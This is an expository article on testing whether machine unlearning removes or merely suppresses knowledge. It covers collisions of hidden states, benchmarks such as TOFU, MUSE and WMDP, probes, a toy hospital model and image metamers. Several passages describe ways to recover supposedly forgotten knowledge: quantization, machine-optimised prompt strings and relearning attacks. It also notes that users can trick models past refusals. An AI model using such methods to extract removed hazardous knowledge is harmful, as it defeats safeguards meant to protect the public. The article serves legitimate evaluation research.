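# Using inputs with identical internal representations to check machine unlearning

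## Removing knowledge from a trained model, and merely hiding it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge or the influence of chosen training data. The demand for it is partly legal, since European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and authors and newspapers have sued AI companies over copyrighted text. Safety researchers also want models to lack knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Researchers try to alter the existing model because deleting the unwanted material from the training data and retraining a large language model from scratch costs far too much to do for every request.

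The BBC reported that the MP Stuart McDonald had become treasurer of the Scottish National Party. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that scores unlearning methods on six criteria using BBC articles and the Harry Potter novels, includes a question about which post McDonald received. A language model trained on the article answers correctly. Suppose an engineer then runs an unlearning method on the model, and it now replies that it does not know or names another post.

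That change has two possible explanations. One is *removal*, in which the knowledge is gone from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behavior), and nobody can recover it without supplying it again. The other is *suppression*, in which the weights still hold the knowledge but the model has stopped expressing it. Someone who only chats with the model can't tell which has happened.

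Some unlearning methods suppress knowledge instead of removing it. Engineers often quantize a model, rounding its weights to a coarse grid of values, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantized models that had already gone through unlearning. One method, applied to the Harry Potter books, left the model with 13% of its original knowledge of them before quantization and about 89% after. Across the methods that also try to protect the model's other abilities, the average rose from 21% to 83% when the weights were rounded to 4 bits each. Rounding adds no facts about Harry Potter, so the unlearned weights must still have held them.

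The likely reason is that these methods barely change the weights. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. A common unlearning method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the material to forget, and engineers usually add a second term that keeps the loss low on other text. They take very small steps to avoid damaging the model. On a 4-bit grid, the spacing between neighbouring values is $\Delta = \max|w|/2^3$, where $\max|w|$ is the largest weight in a block. If that weight is 0.8, the spacing is 0.1, and a weight that unlearning has moved from 0.32 to 0.34 rounds to 0.3, as the original weight does. The rounded unlearned model then closely resembles the rounded original. Larger steps reduce how much of the forgotten material rounding recovers, but they risk harming the model's other abilities.

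### Inside the model

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*, each of which computes new vectors from those of the layer below. The vector or set of vectors that a layer computes for an input is the input's *hidden state*, or representation, at that layer. The *output head* then turns the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. If unlearning has changed only the last steps before the output, a fact can therefore still affect the hidden states without appearing in the text the model produces.

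Researchers commonly use two methods to check for knowledge that a model's output doesn't show. A *probe* is a small separate model trained to read a property or an answer from the hidden states. A *relearning attack* briefly trains the unlearned model further to see whether the lost knowledge returns faster or more fully than the new training explains. Both methods need a baseline, and the best candidate is a *never-trained reference*, a model trained the same way but without the material to be forgotten.

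In symbols, let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the *forget set*, the part whose influence should go. The *retain set* is everything else, $R = D \setminus F$. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the strict definition: unlearning is exact if the model it yields has the same probability distribution as a model trained on $R$ alone. Distributions come in because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data can end with different weights. Exact unlearning is rarely attainable at scale, so most work settles for an approximate version. One of these, which comes from the theory of data privacy, requires for every set $S$ of possible models that

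$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. Here $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ the never-trained reference. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, an observer who receives one of the two can hardly tell which it is.

### Two aims under one name

This definition suits requests to remove records. A patient who withdraws consent wants the hospital's model to be as it would have been without her file, and the never-trained reference is that model. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea in a benchmark of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. Models first learn all the pairs and then unlearn some of them. Because the invented authors appear in no other training data, a reference trained without some of them lacks the answers about them.

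A correctly unlearned model should sometimes still answer questions about the removed text. If another newspaper in the retain set also reported McDonald's appointment, a model that never saw the BBC article would still answer the question, so the unlearned model should too. Matching the reference can also mean losing abilities that a developer would like to keep. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that trained without permission on another model's worked mathematical solutions and became better at mathematics. If it stops reproducing those solutions but keeps a skill that the reference lacks, it has not unlearned them.

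For hazardous knowledge, the standard is whether the model can still produce the information, whatever source it learned it from, so no list of training records defines what to remove. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains roughly 4,000 four-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. A good unlearning method should lower a model's score on these questions while leaving its general ability alone. Li, Pan and colleagues want the knowledge removed because users can trick a model into answering questions it would normally refuse, but a model that lacks the knowledge cannot supply it even then.

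Perfect deletion of records may not achieve that. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that the contents of a school chemistry course are enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that a model without school chemistry would be a poor product. In a copyright example from the same paper, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures included personal photographs that showed him. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about chemical synthesis and hacking, where a model may rebuild a lost capability from harmless knowledge that it kept. It describes privacy as the most workable use of unlearning because privacy deals with specific, identifiable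 records.

Matching a reference model that was never trained on the removed data is enough to protect privacy, but not to remove hazardous knowledge. If the reference model can work out the toxic formula from the chemistry left in its training data, then both it and an unlearned model that matches it perfectly are still hazardous.

Even a request to remove records can be hard to turn into a forget set. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) observe in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song seldom knows which quotations and near-copies in the training data are responsible. When they built forget sets by searching for relevant text, the results varied widely between models and methods, and none achieved selective suppression.

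Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting records and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. Most of the field uses the word more broadly. Under either definition, if the goal was removal, an answer that remains in the weights because of the forget set is a failure.

Removal need not always be the goal. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) argues that suppression may be enough for a commercial product as long as it holds up in expected use. That argument is reasonable for a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and monitors what users do, but much weaker once anyone can download the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks three outcomes by how much access to the model they can withstand: behavioural suppression holds against people who can only send ordinary prompts, a middle level weakens the knowledge without eliminating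 it, and true forgetting holds even against an attacker with full access.

### Why outputs cannot settle the matter

Most published evaluations measure the model's outputs. The most common measure is *forget accuracy*, the share of questions about the forget set that the model still answers correctly. Low forget accuracy can mean that the knowledge was removed or that it was merely hidden, and a lower score is not always better. On a four-choice test, a model with no relevant knowledge scores about 25% by guessing. A score far below that suggests that something in the model steers it away from the right answer, which is hard to do without some trace of what the right answer is. For free-text replies, evaluators often count the words a reply shares with the correct answer. Yoon and colleagues note that on this measure, too, a model never trained on the forget set can score above zero with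 a sensible guess, while a blanket refusal scores close to zero.

Refusals are even weaker evidence of removal, because developers can train a model to reply "I don't know" to a class of questions without removing the underlying knowledge, a problem that Maini and colleagues raised when they introduced TOFU. Confident wrong answers are no better as evidence. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many recent methods work by training the model on incorrect or irrelevant statements about the target. This adds knowledge without removing any, and further questioning can often recover the original knowledge.

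*Membership inference* takes a less direct route. It is a test of whether a given text was in the training data, and it usually relies on the loss, because models predict the texts they trained on unusually well. Lee and colleagues measure how well such a test separates the forget set from similar texts that the model never trained on. The measure, called AUC, is 0.5 when the test does no better than a coin toss. Their privacy score compares the unlearned model with the never-trained reference:

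$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}.$$

The ideal score is zero. A method can miss it by leaving the loss on the forget set too low, or by raising the loss so much that the articles are recognizable as something an engineer tried to erase. Only one of the eight methods tested avoided severe leakage. Even a score of zero would not establish that the knowledge was removed, because the loss is computed from the probabilities at the output head, and a method could bring it to the right level while leaving the knowledge in place.

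Better-designed prompts can recover knowledge that was suppressed rather than removed. Ren and colleagues cite an attack that adds machine-optimised strings of characters to the prompt and recovers 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. A failed attack is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a better attack might recover it. A successful attack can also mislead if it is too powerful. Attackers with access to a model's weights can adjust the input vectors directly instead of choosing words. This can make a model produce text that was not in its training data, so the answer may come from the attack rather than from the model.

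Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, divide the existing checks into behavioural ones, which examine a model's responses, and parametric ones, which examine its weights. Behavioural checks include:

- planting a marker in the records before training, and testing whether the model still reacts to it after unlearning
- membership inference, and attempts to reconstruct the deleted records
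- performance on the forget set, and the amount of training that restores it

A parametric check may use a mathematical proof that the weights are close to those of a retrained model, or a replay of the training logs. Such checks are generally more reliable, but many of the proofs assume a simpler model than a deep network, and a replay needs complete logs. The checks can also give conflicting results. Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passed one criterion and failed another.

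### Looking for distinctions that have disappeared

Hidden states, which lie between the weights and the output, have already provided some evidence. Ren and colleagues compared three groups of TOFU data: a forget set, a retain set, and a set the model had never seen. All three came from the same source and had similar hidden states before unlearning. Afterward, the retained and never-seen groups were still close together, but the forget set had moved far from both. A model that had lost the material ought to treat it like the never-seen group. Instead, unlearning made the forget set easier to distinguish, and methods that scored better tended to separate it more sharply. The researchers interpret this to mean that forget-set questions trigger a display of ignorance. The separation does not prove that the correct answers survive, since a model could recognize a topic after losing its details.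 Still, a reference model never trained on the forget set would have no reason to show this separation.

This suggests a different test, which is to search for inputs that the model's internal states no longer distinguish. Two different inputs form a *collision* if they produce exactly the same hidden state at some layer. Everything above that layer then receives the same numbers, so neither the output head nor a probe can respond to the difference. Suppose that a sentence naming McDonald as treasurer collided with the same sentence naming him as chief whip. From that layer on, the model could not favour the true sentence over the false one.

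The two sentences contain different words, so even a model never trained on any text about McDonald would normally give them different hidden states. A difference between hidden states therefore does not prove that the knowledge survived. This comparison also needs the never-trained reference, to show which inputs a model would distinguish without training on the forget set.

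## What follows when two inputs have the same internal representation

Write $h_\ell(x)$ for the hidden state that layer $\ell$ computes for an input $x$. For a text, this means the whole list of vectors at that layer, one per token. The *equivalence class* of $x$ at layer $\ell$ is the set of all inputs that have exactly the same hidden state there:

$$[x]_\ell = \{\,x' : h_\ell(x') = h_\ell(x)\,\}.$$

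Every input belongs to the class of inputs that share its internal representation, and it collides with every other member of that class. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls this set a pre-image and uses it to study image classifiers.

Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, work through a very small case, a map that takes three numbers and returns two:

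$$f(x, y, z) = (x + 2y + 2z,\; 3x + y + 5z).$$

The inputs $(0,0,0)$ and $(8,1,-5)$ both give $(0,0)$. Adding any multiple of $(8,1,-5)$ to any input does not change the output, so each equivalence class is a straight line. In a real network, the classes are generally curves or curved surfaces of higher dimension. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) traces such surfaces in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The method starts from an input's vectors and takes small steps in directions that do not change the output.

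Their definition differs from the one above in two ways. It requires the same output, which is easier to satisfy than the same hidden state at an earlier layer. It also requires an unbroken path between the two inputs along which the output never changes. A test of unlearning doesn't need this path, because sentences are separate points and most vectors between them don't correspond to any words.

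Two inputs that match at layer $\ell$ also match at layer $\ell+1$, so equivalence classes can grow from one layer to the next but never shrink. At the very top, they are huge. One class contains every photograph that a classifier labels "cat", which doesn't show that the network treats those photographs alike at every layer. A match at a lower layer is therefore stronger evidence that the network treats two inputs alike.

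### Why nothing above the layer can undo a match

Everything above layer $\ell$ works from $h_\ell(x)$, so the model's output has the form $g(h_\ell(x))$, where $g$ stands for the later layers and the output head. If $h_\ell(x') = h_\ell(x)$, then

$$g(h_\ell(x')) = g(h_\ell(x)),$$

because a function has one value for one argument. That is the whole proof, and it works for any $g$. A probe of any size is such a function. So are the later layers after an attacker has retrained them, on whatever data. Retraining may change the response to $x$, but it changes the response to $x'$ in exactly the same way. If $g$ involves chance, as it does when a model samples its next word, the two inputs have the same probabilities.

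Information theory has a more general version, the *data-processing inequality*. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures, in bits, how much learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. As Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, state the inequality, if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

If someone tosses a coin to choose between two colliding inputs, the resulting hidden state contains no information about the outcome of the toss, and neither does anything computed from that state alone. This holds at any layer, provided the hidden state includes everything passed to higher layers, including any copy of the raw input carried by a side connection.

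The match also has to be exact. In a *near-collision*, two hidden states differ by less than a stated tolerance, but a retrained layer could multiply a difference of 0.001 by a thousand. Evidence from near-collisions therefore also needs an argument about how much later layers can amplify small differences.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, tested what happens when inputs match exactly by training small networks on merged inputs. In their main task, the network receives two permutations of five objects and must name the permutation that results from combining them. Of the 120 permutations, half are even and half are odd, depending on whether an even or odd number of swaps produces them. In one condition, the researchers gave all the even permutations one identical input vector and all the odd ones another. Combining an even permutation with an odd one always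 gives an odd one, but each of the 60 odd permutations is an equally common result, so the network can do no better than guess among them and be right one time in 60 on average.

When a network gives several inputs the same internal representation, it must give them all the same answer, so it can do no better than to choose the most common correct answer among them. Jeong and colleagues computed the resulting accuracy limit before training for 163 configurations across four tasks and 17 groups (the algebraic structures that define the tasks). No network exceeded the limit for its own test set. A six-layer transformer levelled off at the same accuracy as a network with one hidden layer. When the researchers also restricted the output weights, the network got exactly 149 of 8,640 test pairs right in each of ten training runs.

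The theorem does not depend on these runs, but they reduce the likelihood that some practical detail, such as rounding, could make the merged inputs distinguishable again. However, the runs imposed the merger at every training step, and the limit does not apply to an attacker who can retrain the layers that do the merging.

An exact match is also much better evidence than a failed probe, because no probe at the next layer, however good, can tell the two inputs apart. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, on each stage of the image classifier ResNet-50. The probe on the first block chose the wrong class for 94% of validation images, and the probe on the last block for 31%. All the information used at the last block had passed through the first, where the linear probe could not extract it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021)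 shows that the data-processing inequality fails if "information" means what a reader with limited data can use, since processing can make information easier to use. So when a probe fails at one layer, a probe at the next may still succeed.

### A match at the last token only

Researchers often record only the vector at the last token, because the output head computes the next word from it. Matching there is a weaker condition than matching at every position. Transformers combine information across a text through *attention*. At each layer, the new vector at a position is partly a weighted mixture of vectors from that position and, in most language models, the positions before it.

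Suppose two inputs have two tokens each, and each token's hidden state is a single number instead of a vector. At some layer, the hidden states are $(3, 5)$ for the first input and $(1, 5)$ for the second, so the last positions match. If the next layer averages the two positions, the last position becomes 4 for the first input and 3 for the second, and they no longer match.

No attention follows the top layer, so if two inputs have the same representation there at the last token, the model must give the same probabilities for the next word. The match doesn't guarantee the same probabilities for the word after that, because once the model has added a word to the text, attention at every layer draws on the earlier positions again, including those that never matched.

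Even if two prompts have matching hidden states at every position of layer $\ell$, their hidden states may differ at the next word the model generates. That word passes through the layers below $\ell$, where the prompts' hidden states may still differ, and attention there can carry the difference into the new word's vector. The proof therefore covers only the two prompts as they stand. To extend it to a long reply, a tester has to append the reply to both prompts and check that the hidden states still match.

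A six-token question and a nine-token paraphrase cannot have identical internal representations, even in a model with no knowledge of the subject, because the representations are lists of different lengths. A fair comparison needs inputs with the same number of tokens.

### What a match leaves open

The proof does not apply to the layers below the match. If two differently worded sentences have the same hidden state at layer 20, the difference between them must have disappeared by that layer, but a probe at layer 19 may still detect it. An attacker who can retrain the lower layers may also be able to preserve it. Relearning attacks usually update the whole network, so a match at layer 20 does not rule them out.

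A match also applies only to the two inputs tested. The sentence that names Stuart McDonald as treasurer might collide with the one that names him as chief whip, while the same two sentences in French do not. Testing more sentences helps, but no finite list covers every wording. Jeong and colleagues could make a claim about all inputs because they built the merger into the network, but a collision found by searching does not support such a claim.

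Exact unlearning avoids these gaps because it sets a standard for the weights themselves. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, consider any "readout function" $f$ that an attacker could compute from a model's weights. It may involve probing any layer, trying any input, or retraining the whole network. With $\Theta'$ for the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ for the never-trained reference, as before, their result is in essence

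$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\Theta')\,\|\,f(\Theta_R)\big) \le \mathrm{KL}\big(\Theta'\,\|\,\Theta_R\big),$$

where KL is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. This is the data-processing argument again, with the weights in place of the hidden state. If the right-hand side is zero, no attack on the weights can tell an unlearned model from one that never saw the data. The difficulty is that training a deep network produces a complicated distribution of weights, and the right-hand side is hard to estimate. Anyone with access to a model can compare two of its hidden states, but the comparison covers far less.

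### Four people and three edits

A toy model shows how a test based on collisions can go wrong. Suppose a hospital's model has learned whether each of four patients has a certain allergy, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each hidden state has three numbers. At layer 1, the first two identify the patient and the third is the answer. Layer 2 keeps only the answer, and the output head multiplies it by a weight $w = 1$.

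| Patient | Allergy | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B | 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| C | 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| D | 0 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The hospital now wants the model to forget all four records. Three engineers each edit a copy, and all three edited copies output 0 for everyone, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. Each copy is correct for two of the four patients, the same accuracy a coin toss would have on average.

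One engineer zeroes the head by setting $w = 0$. This leaves the hidden states unchanged, so the classes at layer 2 are still {A, D} and {B, C}. Someone who learns that B has the allergy can infer that C has it too, and that A and D do not. Training the head on B's record alone would bring $w$ back to 1, and the model would then also answer correctly for C without being retrained on C's record. The classes at layer 2 therefore show that the edit suppressed the records without removing them.

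Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, did much the same thing to a real image classifier to show how easily output tests give the wrong result. They spent 6.2 seconds retraining only its last layer so that it would stop naming one of ten classes of photographs. Of the six methods they compared, this one came closest on membership inference to the reference model, which had never been trained on that class, even though every feature below the last layer was unchanged. They also took models produced by published unlearning methods and gave them new last layers, trained on 2% of the data. Some of these models then scored above 82% on the forgotten class, while the reference model reached at most 41%. The reference model's accuracy shows how much could be learned from the small training set alone.

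Another engineer leaves layer 1 alone and changes layer 2 so that its state is $(0,0,0)$ for every patient. All four patients now collide at layer 2, and a test at that layer passes. This result is correct for layer 2, because any new head on top of it must give all four patients the same answer and so can be right about only two. But the model still contains everything it was supposed to forget, because the third number at layer 1 is still the allergy record. A probe at layer 1 can read it, and retraining layer 2 on B's record could restore C's as well.

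The last engineer erases the answer from layer 1 and lets layer 2 copy the two identifying numbers. The states at both layers are then $(0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$. No two patients have the same state at either layer, so the model fails the test. This is a false alarm, because the edit did remove the knowledge. The weights no longer depend on who has the allergy, and the same edit would have produced exactly the same weights if the true records had been 1, 0, 0, 1.

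*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) proves in general that a model's outputs do not determine what a layer contains. For any model with hidden state $h(x)$ and head $c$, one can attach extra information $q(x)$ to the hidden state and have the head ignore it. The outputs stay the same for every input, whatever $q$ is. In the toy model, $q$ could be a patient's name, the allergy record, or both.

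### Telling questions apart and knowing their answers

The false alarm arises because a model can have different hidden states for two questions without containing the answer to either. Most language models almost never give two different prompts the same hidden state.

Mutual information can hide this distinction if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose someone picks one of the four patients at random and calculates how many bits the state at layer 2 contains about that patient's answer. For the model that kept only identities, the result is one bit, the maximum. The state shows that the patient is B, and B has the allergy. But the person doing the calculation knows about B's allergy from the hospital's files.

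Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reached the general form of this result in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, while studying BERT, an early language model. If every sentence has a unique sequence of vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about any property of the sentence as the sentence itself does. They add that even random vectors would almost certainly be unique. The vectors from a network with random weights could therefore contain all the information in the sentence.

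What matters for unlearning is whether the weights depend on the fact. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, start from a definition of this kind. With $X$ for the training data and $\hat\Theta$ for the trained weights, memorization is

$$I(X;\hat\Theta) = H(X) - H(X \mid \hat\Theta),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the data beforehand and $H(X \mid \hat\Theta)$ is what remains once the weights are known. Treat the four allergy records as four tosses of a fair coin, made before training. The uncertainty beforehand is four bits. The original weights determine all four records, so they contain four bits. The weights of the model that kept only identities leave all four bits uncertain, so they contain none.

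| Model | Classes at layer 2 | Bits at layer 2 about a random patient's answer | Bits in the weights about the four records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | {A, D}, {B, C} | 1 | 4 |
| Head zeroed | {A, D}, {B, C} | 1 | 4 |
| Layer 2 merged | {A, B, C, D} | 0 | 4 |
| Identities only | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns disagree about both of the models that the collision test gets wrong.

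Morris and colleagues then subtract whatever follows from general regularities, because a model that correctly computes $2^{100}$ may have learned arithmetic instead of memorizing that line of its training data. Golatkar and colleagues similarly note that anyone can guess a forgotten photograph of a face shows two eyes, and no unlearning method can prevent this.

The definition is hard to apply directly, because a tester has one model and one set of facts and cannot rerun history with different random outcomes. Morris and colleagues estimate memorization from how well a model compresses a text, which they compute from the probabilities it assigns to the words. In their experiments on random sequences, where there is nothing general to learn, GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. But like every test based on outputs, this estimate can miss information that remains inside the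 model after unlearning. In the toy model, zeroing the head would make the records seem forgotten even though the earlier layers would be unchanged.

Probes look below the output, but they can bring the answers with them. A probe trained on all four patients in the model that kept only identities can simply learn the list: B and C yes, A and D no. It scores 100%, and the knowledge is in the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, which by construction only the probe itself can learn, and subtract:

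$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

With random labels for the four patients, the list-learning probe still scores 100%, so its selectivity is zero. At layer 2 of the original model, no probe can separate B from C or A from D. A probe there scores 100% on the real records but averages only 75% with random labels, so its selectivity is 25 points.

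Pimentel and colleagues reject this approach. They see no difference between a probe that learns a task and a representation that encodes it, and they recommend the most accurate probe available. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the field as still divided between researchers who prefer minimal probes and those who prefer the most expressive ones. For unlearning, a probe's size matters less than its training data. If a tester trains a probe on patients A, B and D and then tests it on C, the probe has to get C's answer from the model. It can do this when the head is zeroed, because C has the same state at layer 2 as B. If only identities are left, even a large probe can do no better than chance on average.

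Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, build this rule into their definition of knowledge, which requires that nobody has fitted the scoring method to the fact under test. For a question $q$, a scoring method $S$ assigns a number to each candidate answer. Knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer $a$ scores higher than an incorrect one $\tilde a$:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big],$$

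where $\Omega$ is the set of such pairs and the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The incorrect answers have to be of the same type as the correct one, so that "Paris" competes with "London" and not with a string of symbols. Full knowledge means ranking every pair correctly under every paraphrase of the question.

The score can come from the output probabilities or from a probe on the hidden states, so the same definition covers expressed and hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tested both on about 1,700 questions with three language models that had not undergone unlearning. The probe measured more knowledge in all three models, 40% more on average. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

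This definition also identifies which collisions matter. If "B has the allergy" and "B does not have the allergy" collide at some layer, every scoring method that uses only that layer must give them the same score, so none can score the true statement higher. A collision between a question about A and a question about D would show much less, because the two questions have the same answer.

The absence of a collision is harder to interpret, because a difference in wording is enough to prevent one. Carefully matched sentences can prevent a probe from telling true from false by the words alone. Suppose one politician is treasurer and another is chief whip. Pairing each name with each post gives four sentences, two true and two false. Every name and every post appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one, so only the pairing distinguishes true from false. If a probe that has never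 trained on these politicians can sort the sentences correctly across many such sets, and the same procedure fails on a never-trained reference, then the unlearned weights still depend on the facts.

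## Image networks that give different pictures the same features

Perception researchers have long worked with *metamers*, stimuli that differ physically but look or sound the same to a person because they produce the same response at some stage of sensory processing. For example, two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same yellow. Computer scientists later began making equivalent inputs for artificial neural networks, at first mainly to visualize what a layer's features (the numbers in its hidden state) contain.

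### Class scores from one picture, content from another

Most early work on adversarial examples dealt with changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice but still alter a classifier's answer. In 2018 Jacobsen and colleagues examined the opposite failure, in which the picture changes a great deal and the network's numbers stay the same. Their definition uses an *oracle* $o$, a source of correct labels such as a human judge. If $G$ is the network up to some layer, then $x^*$ is an *invariance-based adversarial example* for $x$ when

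$$G(x^*) = G(x) \quad\text{but}\quad o(x^*) \neq o(x).$$

Exact pairs of this kind are hard to find in an ordinary classifier, which discards information at many layers and offers no formula for getting from features back to a picture. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network whose layers also run backwards. It turns the $d$ numbers of a picture into $d$ other numbers and loses nothing on the way. The first few of these, $z_s$, are the class scores, and the classifier ignores all the others, $z_n$. To make a pair, the researchers took $z_s$ from one picture and $\tilde z_n$ from another, and ran the network $F$ in reverse:

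$$x^* = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n).$$

They did this with handwritten digits from MNIST and with photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Each time, the new picture looked like the one that had supplied $\tilde z_n$ but had the other picture's class scores. Almost any content could be combined with almost any set of scores. The network classified ImageNet about as well as the standard ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4%. The researchers found the same weakness in an ordinary network, ResNet-152, when they adjusted pixels to search for approximate matches.

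Jacobsen and colleagues attribute these shared features to the usual training objective, which rewards correct answers but doesn't encourage a network to use more evidence than it needs for them. They tested this by adding a single pixel to each image of a digit, whose position indicated the digit's class. An ordinary network made no errors in training. When they removed the pixel, it got 73.8% of the digits wrong, though the digits were as legible as before.

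The information that a classifier ignores may still be inside the network. On normal digits, a second classifier that saw only $z_n$ had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly better than the original classifier's 0.39% on $z_s$. The pictures had the same class scores, but no two had the same full set of numbers, because every layer was reversible. A new training objective pushed the digit's identity out of $z_n$, which raised the second classifier's error to 27.7%. Swapping $z_n$ between pictures then changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

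### Metamers made from noise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for matches at every stage of ordinary networks. For one photograph, the method is:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record its activations $A$ at the chosen stage.
2. Start a new picture as random noise and record its activations $A'$ at the same stage.
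3. Compute the mismatch $\lVert A - A'\rVert / \lVert A\rVert$ and change the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces it. This is gradient descent, but on the picture, with the network's weights fixed. Repeat for 24,000 steps.
4. Keep the picture only if its activations match the photograph's far better than chance, judged on three measures against a million random pairs of training images, and if the network also puts both in the same class.

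The researchers made metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck. Participants saw a picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. They recognized metamers from the early stages of a network, which still resembled the photographs. Recognition fell at later stages and ended near chance, about 6%. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise, but the network still classified them as bears or trucks. This happened in all ten standard networks tested, including five trained on larger datasets, and in networks trained without labels. Metamers made from two speech-recognition networks sounded like noise, but the networks classified them as particular words.

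Much of this seems to be specific to each network. When Feather and colleagues showed the late-stage metamers of a ResNet-50 to other networks, those networks generally failed to recognize them too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) fits one picture to several networks, switching between them every few steps, and finds that the results are usually easier to recognize. Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to make it err, also made metamers more recognizable, but late-stage metamers never became as recognizable as photographs. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) shows that vision transformers, a newer design, can also give very different pictures very similar final features.

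Xu, Jiang and colleagues (*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, 2025) extended the method to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. They kept the links, replaced the data attached to each node with random values, and adjusted those values until the first layer's activations matched those from the original data. In one standard design on the citation dataset Cora, the new data had a cosine similarity of 11% to the original (100% would mean the same direction, 0% no relation), but 96% of the nodes kept their predicted label. Across six designs and five datasets, similarity was at most 47% and label agreement was at least 81%. As in the image networks, matching deeper layers allowed larger differences in the input.

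### Exact matches before the network begins

All metamers found by gradient descent are near-collisions. Feather and colleagues note that the metamers' activations approach those of the photograph but never equal them. Models that answer questions about pictures usually shrink each picture first, and Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, used this step to obtain exact collisions. If shrinking replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, adding 10 to one and subtracting 10 from the other does not change the result. For a common method of halving a picture's width, changing four adjacent columns in the proportions 1, −3, 3 and −1 likewise leaves the result unchanged.

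The researchers used such patterns to draw extra marks on pictures. One version of a picture has three marks and the other has two, so the correct answer to "How many marks are there?" differs, but the model receives the same data for both. The researchers built 45 pairs for three models, and the data matched bit for bit in every pair. They measured the models' output scores for 18 of the pairs, and the scores were identical within each pair.

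Training does not affect these collisions. The same pair would collide in any model that shrinks pictures in the same way, even one with random weights. Because the collision comes from image resizing, finding such a pair in an unlearned model does not show whether the model has forgotten anything.

### Following the directions that change nothing

Xu and colleagues count the independent directions in which a tiny change to an input leaves a network's output unchanged. If the network takes in $d$ numbers and its Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input, has rank $r$, there are $d - r$ such directions. An MNIST digit has $28 \times 28 = 784$ pixels. A classifier returns ten probabilities that must add up to one, so only nine can vary freely and $r$ is at most 9. There are therefore at least 775 such directions whatever the weights are, trained or not. A hidden layer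 with more numbers than the picture has pixels may have no such directions.

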